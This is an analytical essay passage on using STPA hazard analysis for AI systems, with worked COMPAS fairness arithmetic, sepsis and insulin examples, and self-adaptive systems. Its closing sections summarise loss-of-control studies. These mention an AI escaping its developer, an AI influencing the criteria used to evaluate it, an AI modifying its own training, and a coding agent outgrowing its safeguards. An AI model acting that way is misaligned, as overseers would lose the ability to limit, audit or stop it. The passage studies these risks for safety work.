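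Adding a regulator to the control diagram also doesn't settle what the regulator should do. Hedden and Raghavan report a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Creel, a philosopher who has written several critiques of shared algorithms, would prefer individual firms to add some randomness to their decisions. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove in one algorithm than in many. A regulator persuaded by this argument might leave the shared model in place and inspect it closely.

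Research on algorithmic harm offers other ways to look for the problem. One is to measure outcome homogenisation directly by following the same people across many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Pluralism* suggests looking for severe bottlenecks, meaning points that people must pass to reach many different opportunities. An analyst can use either method without first finding a controller. However, both methods stop earlier than STPA does, because measuring a bottleneck does not identify which decision caused it or who could change it.

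### When no controller has authority

Air traffic controllers know where the aircraft are, can order a pilot to wait, and work to agreed separation distances. There may be nobody with comparable powers in the hiring market, especially if the employers are in different countries.

One response is to treat the missing controller as a finding of the analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does this with a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which checks a written plan for gaps in control. The analysts examined AI developers' public documents and the laws that apply to them, and found four tasks with no named person or team responsible, including assessing catastrophic risk and using the power to pause or restrict a model. The documents also name someone who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. The developers may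 have assigned these tasks privately, and if they have not, their executives can do so immediately.

The gap is harder to fill when it lies between companies. The same analysts drew their boundary around a single developer and left out losses to society, arguing that mixing the two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". This is reasonable for one developer and follows the handbook's advice on boundaries, but if every developer does the same, nobody's analysis will include harm that arises between them.

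Long (2026), a doctoral student who works among safety assurance researchers at the University of York, describes this difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. The paper concerns safety assurance in general, the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe. Designers who draw the boundary too small fail to address some of the risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too big have to answer for risks they cannot control. Long also notes that definitions of harm vary, and argues that applying assurance methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems from agent foundations, the theoretical study of how intelligent agents work. This criticism would apply to STPA's rivals too. It also fits STPA imperfectly, because assurance, as Long describes it, usually covers only the conditions a system was designed for, whereas an STPA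 analyst assumes the worst about the environment.

Defenders also reply that control doesn't have to come from an official. Leveson and Thomas use the word broadly enough to include the courts and individual self-interest. Leveson denies that social systems are impossible to control and points to stock markets, which have procedures for halting trading during a panic.

The stock market example works because an exchange has the authority to stop trades. Self-interest is less dependable, since in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model it leads both firms to choose the shared algorithm. Courts can act only if someone brings a case, and an applicant with ten rejections may never discover that one model produced them all. Counting such influences as control also makes the later steps of STPA harder, because an analyst cannot easily say when a command from self-interest comes too late or what feedback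 is missing.

An analysis of the hiring market can still be useful to a legislator deciding whether to create a regulator, because it can specify what powers and information the regulator would need. Until the regulator exists, nobody is obliged to meet the analyst's requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* raises a harder version of the problem. If AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence turned out to be uncontrollable, nobody could build an effective control structure for it, and the paper asks whether modelling the world in this way would then have any value.

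## Whether diffuse harm can be stated as losses and hazards

An analyst has to state a harm as a loss and a hazard before anyone can say which controller should prevent it. COMPAS, a score that American courts and jails use to predict whether a person will reoffend, is a useful test of whether diffuse harm fits that form. A county makes thousands of decisions with the score, hardly anyone can prove that a particular decision was wrong, and people still dispute whether the decisions as a whole are unfair.

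COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) draws on 137 questions and produces scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study of a New Mexico jail, reports that hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS and that their cut-offs can differ. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), has published which facts go into each score but not how much each one counts.

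### COMPAS as the PHASE guideline analyses it

Rismani and colleagues use COMPAS as the running example in their PHASE guideline. They name four losses: Northpointe's reputation (L1), justice (L2), the judge's credibility (L3) and privacy (L4). They then draw three system boundaries, each with its own hazards.

| Boundary | Hazards |
|---|---|
| A judge's use of COMPAS in a criminal trial | The judge does not understand the prediction [L2, L3]; the judge misuses the prediction [L2, L3]; the judge misuses the system [no loss given] |
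| Curating the data | The data are not properly anonymised [L1, L4]; the data are of low quality [L1, L2]; the data do not cover specific racial groups [L2, L3] |
| Developing the model | The model cannot predict reoffending accurately [L1, L2, L3]; the developers do not understand how it makes its predictions [L1, L2] |

Steps 3 and 4 of the analysis cover one command, in which the judge enters data into COMPAS. The command is unsafe if the judge enters incorrect information or leaves out key information, and both mistakes lead to the hazard "The judge misuses the system". In the loss scenarios, the judge may not know what data COMPAS needs, or the platform may not let the judge enter all of it. In either case, the platform returns a score without feedback on the quality of the data.

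The missing feedback is a sensible finding, but the judge is probably the wrong controller. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the questionnaire when the jail books them, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 audit by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. In the jail that Severson studied, trained staff assess defendants within 72 hours of admission. An analyst who checked this would make the jail staff responsible for entering the data and show the judge as only receiving the score.

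That is easy to correct in a teaching example. A larger problem is that the example follows a mistake in one person's case, whereas ProPublica objected to a pattern across thousands of cases. That pattern could appear even if everyone entered the data correctly.

### Checking the hazards against the handbook's tests

The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that its designers or operators can control and never want, and the description must not use words like "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas add that the wording should not depend on the cause, so that the same hazard applies whether a broken part, a design error or a human mistake leads to it.

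"The data do not cover specific racial groups" comes closest to qualifying as a hazard. It describes the data team's output, which the team can change, and anyone can check the statement once the analyst has named the groups. The two hazards about people who do not understand the predictions are really causes. They describe a judge or developers with a wrong process model, which belongs in step 4.

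Other hazards are correctly placed but too vague. "Accurately" needs a measure and a threshold, and Northpointe had already cited both. The measure is concordance, the share of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in which the reoffender has the higher score. By a rule of thumb in the company's own study, 70% or more is satisfactory. ProPublica measured 63.6% and Northpointe reported 68%, so by this standard the hazard existed even on the company's figures.

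"The judge misuses the system" fails as a hazard because it describes one controller's action rather than the state of the system. It also assumes a human cause, which excludes cases where a judge properly uses a bad score. "Misuses" has the same fault as "unsafe" because it doesn't specify what wrong use would be. The hazard isn't linked to a loss, so an engineer cannot trace the data-entry mistake to any harm. Whether it is controllable depends on the analyst's employer, since a court system can set rules for judges and a software company cannot.

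A reader might still want to keep the entry about misuse on the list, because it records a reasonable fear that judges will give a score too much weight or use it for a purpose it does not suit. A rule against naming components can also seem pedantic when the judge's use of the score is the whole system under study. Deleting the entry would remove that fear from the analysis, so it is better to find out what people mean by misuse.

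The Wisconsin Supreme Court partly answered this for its own state in July 2016, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing "if used properly, observing the limitations and cautions set forth herein". equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* quotes the ruling in defence of the product, but an analyst can use the ruling to define misuse. The hazard might become "Defendants are serving sentences that relied on COMPAS outside the limits in the Wisconsin ruling [L2, L3]". Someone can check court records for this state, whatever caused it. A judge's decision to go beyond the limits then becomes an unsafe control action in step 3.

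### A hazard in a population of decisions

The hazard about accuracy can also describe many decisions together. This version is an illustration, with an arbitrary threshold:

> Among defendants scored in one calendar year who do not reoffend during two years of follow-up, the county's pretrial scoring classifies Black defendants as medium or high risk more often than white defendants, by more than 5 percentage points [L2].

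It has four parts that the original lacked:

- **Group:** Black defendants who do not reoffend, compared with white defendants who do not
- **Rate:** the share with a medium or high score
- **Threshold:** a gap of 5 percentage points
- **Period:** one year of scores, with two years of follow-up for each person

This version passes the handbook's tests. The gap is a property of the whole system because it depends on the questions, the model, the cut-off and the people who come through the jail. A single decision cannot have such a gap, just as one aircraft cannot violate minimum separation by itself. The county can change the gap by moving the cut-off or dropping the score. It also has the records it needs, unlike employers who unknowingly share a hiring model.

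Broward County far exceeded such a threshold, according to ProPublica's figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium or high scores, a gap of about 21 points.

For a hazard of this kind, the analyst in Step 3 cannot point to one score as the unsafe command, because a defendant with a 50% chance of reoffending may not reoffend, and that does not prove the score wrong. The county's decision to keep its cut-off when the gap exceeds the threshold is a better candidate. The county has to wait two years after the last score of the year for feedback on that decision.

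The rate is also harder to measure than a distance between aircraft. Records show only arrests, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) warns that many offenders are never caught. It cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the measured gap between groups may be misleading. Records also can't show whether people who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released.

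The measured gap is also less reliable when the groups are small. Suppose a county has 100 non-reoffenders in each of two groups, and the true rate of wrong labels is 30% in both. Chance alone would produce a measured gap of more than 5 points in a given direction in about one year out of five. The county would need a higher threshold, a longer measurement period or a minimum group size. ProPublica's gap is much too large for chance to explain, since it came from 1,795 Black and 1,488 white non-reoffenders.

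Mistakes in the data affect some rates more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the cut-off date for scores in ProPublica's dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed the share of high-scoring people who reoffended, which depends on how many reoffenders are in the data. The gap in the illustrative hazard hardly changed, because it compares only people who did not reoffend.

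### Who chooses the threshold

Engineers can calculate a time limit for aircraft brakes, but no calculation determines how large a gap between Black and white defendants is acceptable.

The county's cut-off for medium risk is also a value judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly labelling someone who would not reoffend. At 2.6 times, it makes sense to label anyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds about 28%. At 15 times, the threshold falls to about 6%, which would probably cover nearly every defendant in Broward County. An analyst can calculate the threshold but has no authority to decide how much a defendant's liberty is worth.

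The handbook allows management, regulators or customers to define the losses. For COMPAS, management is the company that sells it, and the customers are courts and jails. Neither group includes the defendants or the people a released defendant might hurt. A public body with authority over the courts, such as a legislature or a state supreme court, should therefore set both numbers after hearing from those people. The Wisconsin ruling shows that a court can limit how a score is used, though it is harder to agree on a number than on a general caution.

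The analyst's job is to explain what each possible threshold would mean and to record who chose the threshold. Until someone chooses, the analyst can leave it blank and continue with the later steps, but nobody can tell whether the system is in the hazardous state.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

Suppose three stakeholders each propose a hazard about COMPAS, and the analyst inverts all three to get safety constraints:

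- People labelled high risk must be equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- People who do not reoffend must be equally likely to get a high-risk label, whichever group they belong to.
- People who do reoffend must be equally likely to get a low-risk label, whichever group they belong to.

Each constraint sounds fair, but a county normally cannot meet all three. Chouldechova proved this with an equation that holds within any group:

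> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

The equation can be derived by counting people. The base rate and the false negative rate (FNR) give the number of reoffenders with a high-risk label. The positive predictive value (PPV) then gives the number of non-reoffenders with that label, and dividing this number by the total number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

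In a hypothetical example with two groups of 3,000 people, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.35 for both groups. Half of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 975 | 780 |
| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 525 | 420 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled high risk | 650 | 520 |
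| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk go on to reoffend, so the label means the same thing in each. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to get the label as someone in group B who will not reoffend. This conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates of reoffending, the score never wrongly labels anyone high risk, or nobody is labeled high risk.

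The argument over COMPAS in 2016 followed this pattern. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while false negative rates were 28% and 48%. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion, partly because the positive predictive values were similar, at 63% and 59% in ProPublica's own tables. Both sides' arithmetic was correct. In the data Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% and 39%, so similar predictive values made unequal error rates unavoidable. Correcting the dataset would lower these base rates, but the proof applies whenever they differ.

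Researchers have since added to the list of possible constraints. *Reevaluating COMPAS* considers base rate tracking, which roughly requires the groups' scores to differ by as much as their reoffending rates do.

These measures cannot all be equal across groups, and Chouldechova sets out the options. Keeping the PPVs equal and lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the white level would raise their FNR, the share of reoffenders the score misses, to about 70%. Letting the PPVs differ may be better in some cases, and even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates. In the example above, a PPV of about 69% for group A would make both error rates equal across groups. However, the equation shows only what is mathematically possible, and the available scores may not achieve it. A county can also use different cut-offs for each group, but then two people with the same score may get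 different labels because of their race.

Thresholds help settle whether the constraints conflict. "Must be equal" is impossible to meet here, but "must not differ by more than 10 points" may be achievable. An analyst who derives constraints only by inverting the hazards would miss this, so a numerical check that the constraints can all be met together would be worth adding to step 1.

Dropping COMPAS would satisfy all three constraints as written. STPA allows this because a constraint does not prescribe a solution. But judges would still decide whom to detain, and the equation applies to any method of sorting people into two groups, including a judge's opinion, even if nobody has counted the judge's errors.

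### Finding losses when stakeholders disagree

Ranking the losses does not help with these three constraints, because an analyst using PHASE's list would trace all of them to the loss of justice. The analyst first has to split that loss into three: defendants who would not have reoffended lose their liberty, people suffer injury or theft when a defendant with a low score reoffends, and defendants lose equal treatment if a label means different things for different groups. People can then argue about which loss matters most.

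None of the four losses in Rismani and colleagues' COMPAS example is an injury, so the example leaves out the possible victims of violent reoffending. Yet their own three classes of loss begin with death and injury, and COMPAS includes a score for violent reoffending. Two of the four losses concern the standing of the company and the judge.

They recommend several ways of finding losses, including the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022). The paper reviews 172 articles and frameworks and groups every harm they describe into five categories. The COMPAS examples in the table are illustrative.

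| Category | Meaning | Possible loss from COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | High scores strengthen the belief that Black people are criminals |
| Allocative | The system withholds opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups | A defendant loses a job while in jail |
| Quality of service | The system works less well for some groups | Scores are less reliable for women |
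| Interpersonal | The technology damages relations between people or communities | Answers about family and friends reach people who should not see them |
| Social system | The system increases inequality or destabilises society | Repeated detention makes poor neighbourhoods poorer |

PHASE's example covers only representational, allocative and interpersonal losses. Checking the other two categories might have revealed ProPublica's finding that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who reads the label the same way for both will therefore overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

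Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy's categories overlap and that a single system can cause several kinds of harm at once. The literature they reviewed mostly reflects Eurocentric views and leaves out much of the work of community campaigners. They also warn that a list can make people less likely to think of harms that are not on it. The taxonomy prompts the analyst to consider harms, but it does not rank them or indicate how much of each is acceptable.

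Analysts can also find losses through value-sensitive design, in which they identify what different people value and where those values conflict. The handbook also derives losses from stakeholders' values, but value-sensitive design puts more emphasis on the conflicts. For COMPAS, a defendant values a fair chance of release, a neighbour values safety, and a jail manager may value a quick and consistent procedure. The analyst would record that a lower cut-off may protect the neighbour but reduce the defendant's chance of release, instead of listing both values under "justice".

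Rismani and colleagues also recommend participatory research, in which the people affected help to identify the losses. An analyst might interview people who have had a COMPAS score, their families, defence lawyers and victims of crime. An analyst who spoke only to Northpointe's customers could easily miss the false positives. In the audit dispute, Northpointe said that the score serves those customers well because it is unbiased and its 60% accuracy beats a coin flip. ProPublica pointed out in reply that the customers are mainly judges, and that "things look very different" from the perspective of defendants whom the score wrongly classifies as future criminals.

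Participation is unlikely to make a defendant and a victim agree. Rismani and colleagues hope that a formal list of losses will push stakeholders towards consensus about which harms to prioritise, but STPA can begin without consensus because both parties can put their losses on the list. They will disagree again when someone has to set a threshold or choose between constraints, but by then the disagreement will at least be about specific numbers.

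### What the worst-case clause lets in

In STPA, a system state is a hazard if it will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For AI, this definition seems to include almost every output. If COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score of 2, the judge may release someone who then kills, and if it gives a 9, the judge may jail someone harmless. Every possible score leads to a loss in some environment, and so does nearly any sentence a chatbot writes, if the wrong person reads it at the wrong moment.

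Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be a state that should be prevented, which rules out "aircraft in flight". The same rule excludes "COMPAS gives a defendant a high score", because COMPAS is meant to give some defendants high scores. A score based on another person's criminal record is a hazard, because nobody ever wants it and staff can check for it.

This rule works well when people can tell a bad output from a good one, but they usually cannot do so for a prediction about one person. This is another reason to state the hazard for a population. A county can decide never to accept a gap of more than 5 points, even though it accepts every individual score that contributes to the gap.

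The choice of system boundary also limits what the clause covers. If the system is only the model, the judge is part of the environment, and the analyst has to assume that the judge will follow the score blindly. If the system includes the court, the judge is a controller. The analyst then examines the judge's behaviour in steps 3 and 4, and the court can set rules for it.

The environment still affects how much harm a hazard does. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between two groups by the difference in their FPRs multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With FPRs of 43% and 29%, and penalties of 100 days and none, non-reoffenders in group A spend about 14 more days in jail on average than those in the other group.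 Some authorities instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may be a benefit. The gap in FPRs is still a hazard under the worst-case definition, just as a radioactive release is still a hazard when the wind blows it out to sea.

The clause is less helpful when stakeholders disagree about whether an output is bad. Suppose a chatbot gives an accurate answer that persuades many readers to change their vote. Some people would want to prevent this, and others would call the answer useful information. The rule about states "we never want" depends on who "we" are, and rewriting the hazard as a rate does not settle whose view counts.

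It also makes it easy to link a hazard to a loss without much evidence. An analyst could write that unequal error rates lead to a loss of public trust in the courts, and under some conditions they would. But trust may fall for many other reasons, and a county that closed the gap in error rates might see no change. For a loss like this, the link recorded by the number in brackets after the hazard is only a hypothesis, and the analyst should be able to explain how the hazard would lead to the loss before asking a court to act on it.

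## Whether a control structure can represent AI systems that keep changing

After listing the losses and hazards, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. With AI, this diagram can go out of date even though the equipment stays the same. For example, one of the three cases behind PHASE is a sepsis model for preterm infants, which estimates each infant's risk and raises an alarm when the risk is high. A hospital rule determines whether doctors can treat the alarm as advice or must act on it, so changing the rule would change who decides on treatment.

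### The sepsis alarm as advice and as an order

Rismani and colleagues drew a diagram for each case. If doctors may ignore the alarm, the doctor is at the top and has two commands, one to order a blood test and one to diagnose and treat the infant. The alarm reaches the doctor as feedback. If doctors must follow the alarm, the model moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a third command.

The analysis of clinical use lists three hazards: the doctor misunderstands the model's output (H1), wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics (H2), or diagnoses sepsis too late (H3). The same event can lead to these hazards in both cases but appears in different steps of the analysis. The table is an illustration based on their findings.

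| Event | Doctors may ignore the alarm | Doctors must follow the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for an infant at high risk | Step 4: missing feedback explains why the doctor orders no test | Step 3: the model does not give the alarm [H3] |
| Alarm for an infant without sepsis | Step 4: false feedback explains why the doctor prescribes antibiotics | Step 3: the model gives the alarm when the infant is well [H2] |
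| Alarm comes hours late | Step 4: delayed feedback explains the late diagnosis | Step 3: the model gives the alarm too late [H3] |

Leveson and Thomas expect some mistakes about who controls whom, but say they usually make little difference to the results, because a problem missed in step 3 turns up as faulty feedback in step 4. Rismani and colleagues disagree, arguing that giving AI fixed roles hides important risks.

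Leveson and Thomas seem to be right about the list of dangerous events. The bigger difference is who has to prevent them. When the alarm is advice, inverting the doctor's unsafe control action gives a rule for the doctor, who must order a test for an infant with signs of sepsis even if no alarm sounds. When the alarm is an order, the analyst also gets a rule for the model, which must raise an alarm for every infant at high risk. No statistical model can guarantee that, so the hospital would need to decide how many missed cases it will accept.

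Machines whose output is sometimes advice and sometimes an order existed long before modern AI. One is TCAS, which warns airline pilots of possible collisions and which Leveson helped to certify in the early 1990s. Pilots must not act solely on its traffic advisories, but they are supposed to follow its resolution advisories, which are instructions for avoiding the other aircraft, even if air traffic control tells them something else. They can switch resolution advisories off during take-off and some landings. Leveson and Thomas treat TCAS as a controller alongside air traffic control and the airline.

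With TCAS, though, the change of role is explicit, whereas doctors might gradually start following every sepsis alarm without any change in the rules. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, so the alarm would still be feedback in the diagram, and the analyst would record the doctors' overreliance as a cause in step 4.

If the hospital changes the rule, one diagram can cover both cases. Neither published diagram includes the hospital's management, but an analyst could add it above the doctor, with the command "require doctors to follow the alarm". The analyst can then examine the change of role like any other decision. Giving the command would be unsafe if, for example, the model performs badly on the hospital's smallest infants.

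### Learned behaviour that developers cannot inspect

For the sepsis model, an analyst can describe how the controller makes its decisions. The model uses linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its developers can see which inputs raised an infant's score.

The insulin agent is harder to describe. PHASE asks the analyst to specify four things about a controller:

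- **Goal:** what it is trying to achieve, and within what limits
- **Actions:** what it can do
- **Observations:** what information it receives
- **Model:** how it understands the process it controls

The control diagram shows the agent's actions and observations, but not the understanding of the patient that the agent learned. The agent's goal is also uncertain. Rismani and colleagues treat the reward model as the agent's control algorithm, but the reward only shapes the agent during training, and the agent may have learned something slightly different from what the developers encouraged.

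The diagram is still usable with these gaps, but they make step 4 less informative. For the working pump, Rismani and colleagues found seven general causes of a wrong dose. Five concern the pump or the glucose monitor, such as a monitor that takes readings too rarely, and an engineer can fix most of these directly. The other two are a badly designed reward and "improper design and training" of the algorithm. That last cause hardly explains why the agent gives a wrong dose. For a more useful explanation, the analyst would have to test the agent, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did with their drone.

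### Uses that nobody listed

A general-purpose tool has no natural boundary, so Rismani and colleagues analysed a text-to-image tool in one use, making a filmmaker's storyboard. Their results hold for that use, but others may use the tool to make advertisements or medical illustrations.

In one of their loss scenarios, the product team does not explain what the tool is for or who will use it, so the team responsible for ethical requirements falls back on generic guidelines. The filters then exclude images that matter to a particular culture. Better communication could solve this problem for a medical device, but when people can use a tool for almost anything, the product team cannot fully explain what it is for or who will use it.

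The TCAS specification offers a partial solution. It states that the system gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude, so aviation authorities know they must keep such aircraft out of the airspace or accept the risk. An AI developer could record that it had tested its filters only on storyboard prompts in English. If it runs the tool itself, it could then check its records for other uses, but this would be much harder if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

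### Retraining and new abilities

PHASE advises analysts to update their work when the system changes, especially if the control diagram changes. However, retraining a model often leaves the diagram unchanged. A retrained sepsis model may raise alarms for different infants while every box and arrow stays the same, so an analyst who waits for the diagram to change will miss the change in the model's behavior.

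Other updates do change the diagram. Rismani and colleagues note that some generative systems develop abilities that could amount to new control actions. Suppose an update lets the image tool publish pictures directly on the filmmaker's website. In the original analysis, the filmmaker decided what to publish. In step 3, the analyst checks each command in the diagram, so nobody will check the new one until someone adds it.

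### Feedback that arrives late or never

An arrow in a control diagram looks the same whether feedback takes a minute or a year. STPA does account for delays, treating a late command as a type of unsafe control action and late feedback as a possible cause of one. But delays are a bigger problem when the system itself keeps changing. If a county retrained a risk score every six months and needed two years to learn who reoffended, it would have produced four newer versions by the time it had the first results for the original.

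An analyst could write the expected delay beside each feedback arrow and compare it with the time between updates. If the delay is longer, the people in charge need a quicker measure, such as a test before each release. They also need evidence that the test predicts the harm they care about.

Some feedback never arrives. An artist whose harmless prompt is blocked may give up, and the image company will not learn what the artist wanted to make. When a doctor gives antibiotics after an alarm and the infant stays well, it can be hard to tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked.

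The diagram can show that feedback is missing, but adding an arrow doesn't always make the information available. While the Dutch hospital ran the sepsis model in the background, the alarms could not affect treatment, so researchers could compare the model's predictions with what happened under ordinary care. This feedback becomes less reliable once doctors start using the model.

### Assumptions that stop being true

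Rismani and colleagues claim that traditional STPA does not typically consider capabilities that outgrow their safeguards, because people have applied it to "systems with fixed capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with chapter 6 of the handbook, where Leveson and Thomas list several accident causes that involve change, including components and people behaving differently over time.

One of their examples resembles an outdated safety test for an AI model. In the 1970s, a chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert and unable to contribute to an accident. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it was connected with explosions at two of the company's plants. The company's engineers still assumed the catalyst was inert when they designed another plant, which later had a serious accident too.

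Leveson and Thomas propose catching such changes with assumption-based leading indicators, which are signs that risk is rising before an accident happens. Analysts record the assumptions on which the system's safety depends, and somebody checks whether they still hold. For example, the designers of TCAS assumed that each aircraft could fly at up to 600 knots, so the system has to protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200. They also assumed there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles during the system's first two decades or so. If aircraft become faster or the skies busier than assumed, engineers have to review the calculations based on these numbers.

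The midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen when nobody checks. The safety of the system depended on three assumptions about people:

- Two air traffic controllers would be on duty.
- Pilots would follow TCAS if it conflicted with air traffic control.
- Airlines would train pilots to do so.

The control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for a while, and the airline involved had not been training its pilots this way for a long time. Nobody knows whether pilots had ignored TCAS in earlier conflicts, because nobody had checked.

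Checking every assumption continuously would take a lot of resources. Leveson and Thomas therefore use signposts, which are events that trigger a check, such as a reduction in the required distance between aircraft. For each indicator, they recommend recording the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. They also recommend agreeing on the response beforehand, because people often explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. The table illustrates this for the sepsis model.

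| Assumption | How to check it | When | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors overrule the alarm when their own examination disagrees | Compare alarms with the doctors' notes and orders | Every month | Retrain the doctors and review the hazards of overreliance |
| Infants resemble those in the training data | Compare their ages, weights and test results | Every three months, and when admission rules change | Stop showing alarms for groups that differ |
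| The installed model is the version the hospital tested | Compare version numbers | At every update | Restore the tested version |

STPA's developers had therefore considered changing systems well before PHASE. Rismani and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that analysts often overlook the problem in practice. The handbook covers leading indicators in a separate chapter from the four-step tutorial, and an analyst who stops after step 4 may never write down the assumptions.

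### Systems that change their own behaviour

Researchers had also adapted the four steps themselves to changing systems before PHASE appeared. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) covers systems that change their behaviour while running. For example, an autonomous vehicle might adjust its brake controller to suit the road, and a bad adjustment could make the brakes less effective.

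Diemert and Weber divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, such as braking, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system, decides whether to change it, and carries out any changes. The managing system also stores knowledge about the managed system and its environment, which Diemert and Weber treat as a shared process model. They argue that earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems looked for causes only in the managed system, although the managing system can cause accidents too.

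After drawing the control structure, the analyst sorts the possible changes into four types, which determine what the analyst must consider in steps 3 and 4. The sepsis examples are illustrative.

| Type | What the managing system can do | Example for a sepsis warning system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that do not affect safety | Change the colours on the screen |
| I | Choose from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | Switch between two approved ways of sounding the alarm |
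| II | Choose from a fixed list after checking that the conditions for an option hold | Use a model for very small infants after confirming the infant's weight |
| III | Make changes that engineers could not list or show to be safe in advance | Retrain the model on last month's patients |

For Type III, the system has to assess each change while it is running and add the results to its safety case. A design-stage analysis can specify this assessment but can't supply its results.

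Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems from the research literature and concluded that it works for safety-critical ones. Their definition requires a system to adapt by itself, but developers usually decide when to retrain an AI model. The same diagram should be useful if the development team replaces the managing system. An unsafe control action might then be "the development team installs a new model before testing it on the smallest infants". As with the hospital rule, the analyst represents a change by adding whoever makes it to the control structure.

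### What remains new for AI

The assumptions behind TCAS are mostly easy to check. An aviation authority can look up the top speed of a new aircraft and count the aircraft in a busy area. It is harder for a developer to confirm that an AI model cannot perform a task, because a model that fails a test may still succeed with clearer instructions or better tools.

The developer also has to know which abilities to test for. Engineers decide how fast an aircraft should fly, but a large model can acquire abilities that nobody specified. Classifying its retraining as a Type III change correctly implies that each update needs an assessment, but does not establish what the assessment should include.

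PHASE's extra class of loss scenarios reminds analysts to consider new abilities, but it doesn't solve either problem.

### Two studies of loss of control over AI

Two recent studies that share an author apply these ideas to the danger that people lose control of AI. Mylius had already argued in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers of the most capable models should use STPA.

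*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, tries to clarify what "loss of control" means. Some people use the term for a powerful AI suddenly escaping from its developer, and others for society slowly becoming dependent on AI. The study adopts STAMP's broader view, in which people have lost control of a system once it operates outside its safety constraints. By this definition, the Mars Polar Lander also counts as a loss of control. Analysts can therefore study extreme and ordinary accidents in the same way, although the definition doesn't show which ones people could recover from.

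The analysts examine each part of a simple control loop: the controller's algorithm and process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and any delays. For each part, they list characteristics of AI that could cause a loss of control. These lists serve as prompts for people who run AI systems, and they demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The general hazard is a system operating outside its safety constraints, and the analysts stress that an AI can contribute to this while working exactly as its developers trained it to.

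The analysts chose a single loop and considered the system only while it is operating. They have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems where humans and AI share control, or systems with no single controller. They also leave out AI that modifies its own training. In Diemert and Weber's terms, such an AI would be both the managing and the managed system, so a change could affect the part that is supposed to assess it.

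*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) examines a narrower case, the imagined company whose programmers use a coding agent. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

The STPA diagram has three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The controlled process is the company's code. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes, because others give them instructions. The analysts identify eight hazards. One is that the AI system influences the criteria by which the company evaluates it. They examine another in most detail, shortened here:

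- **Hazard:** the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use
- **Losses:** proprietary information; human control over the company's code and infrastructure
- **Constraint:** the safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times
- **If the constraint fails:** the company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover
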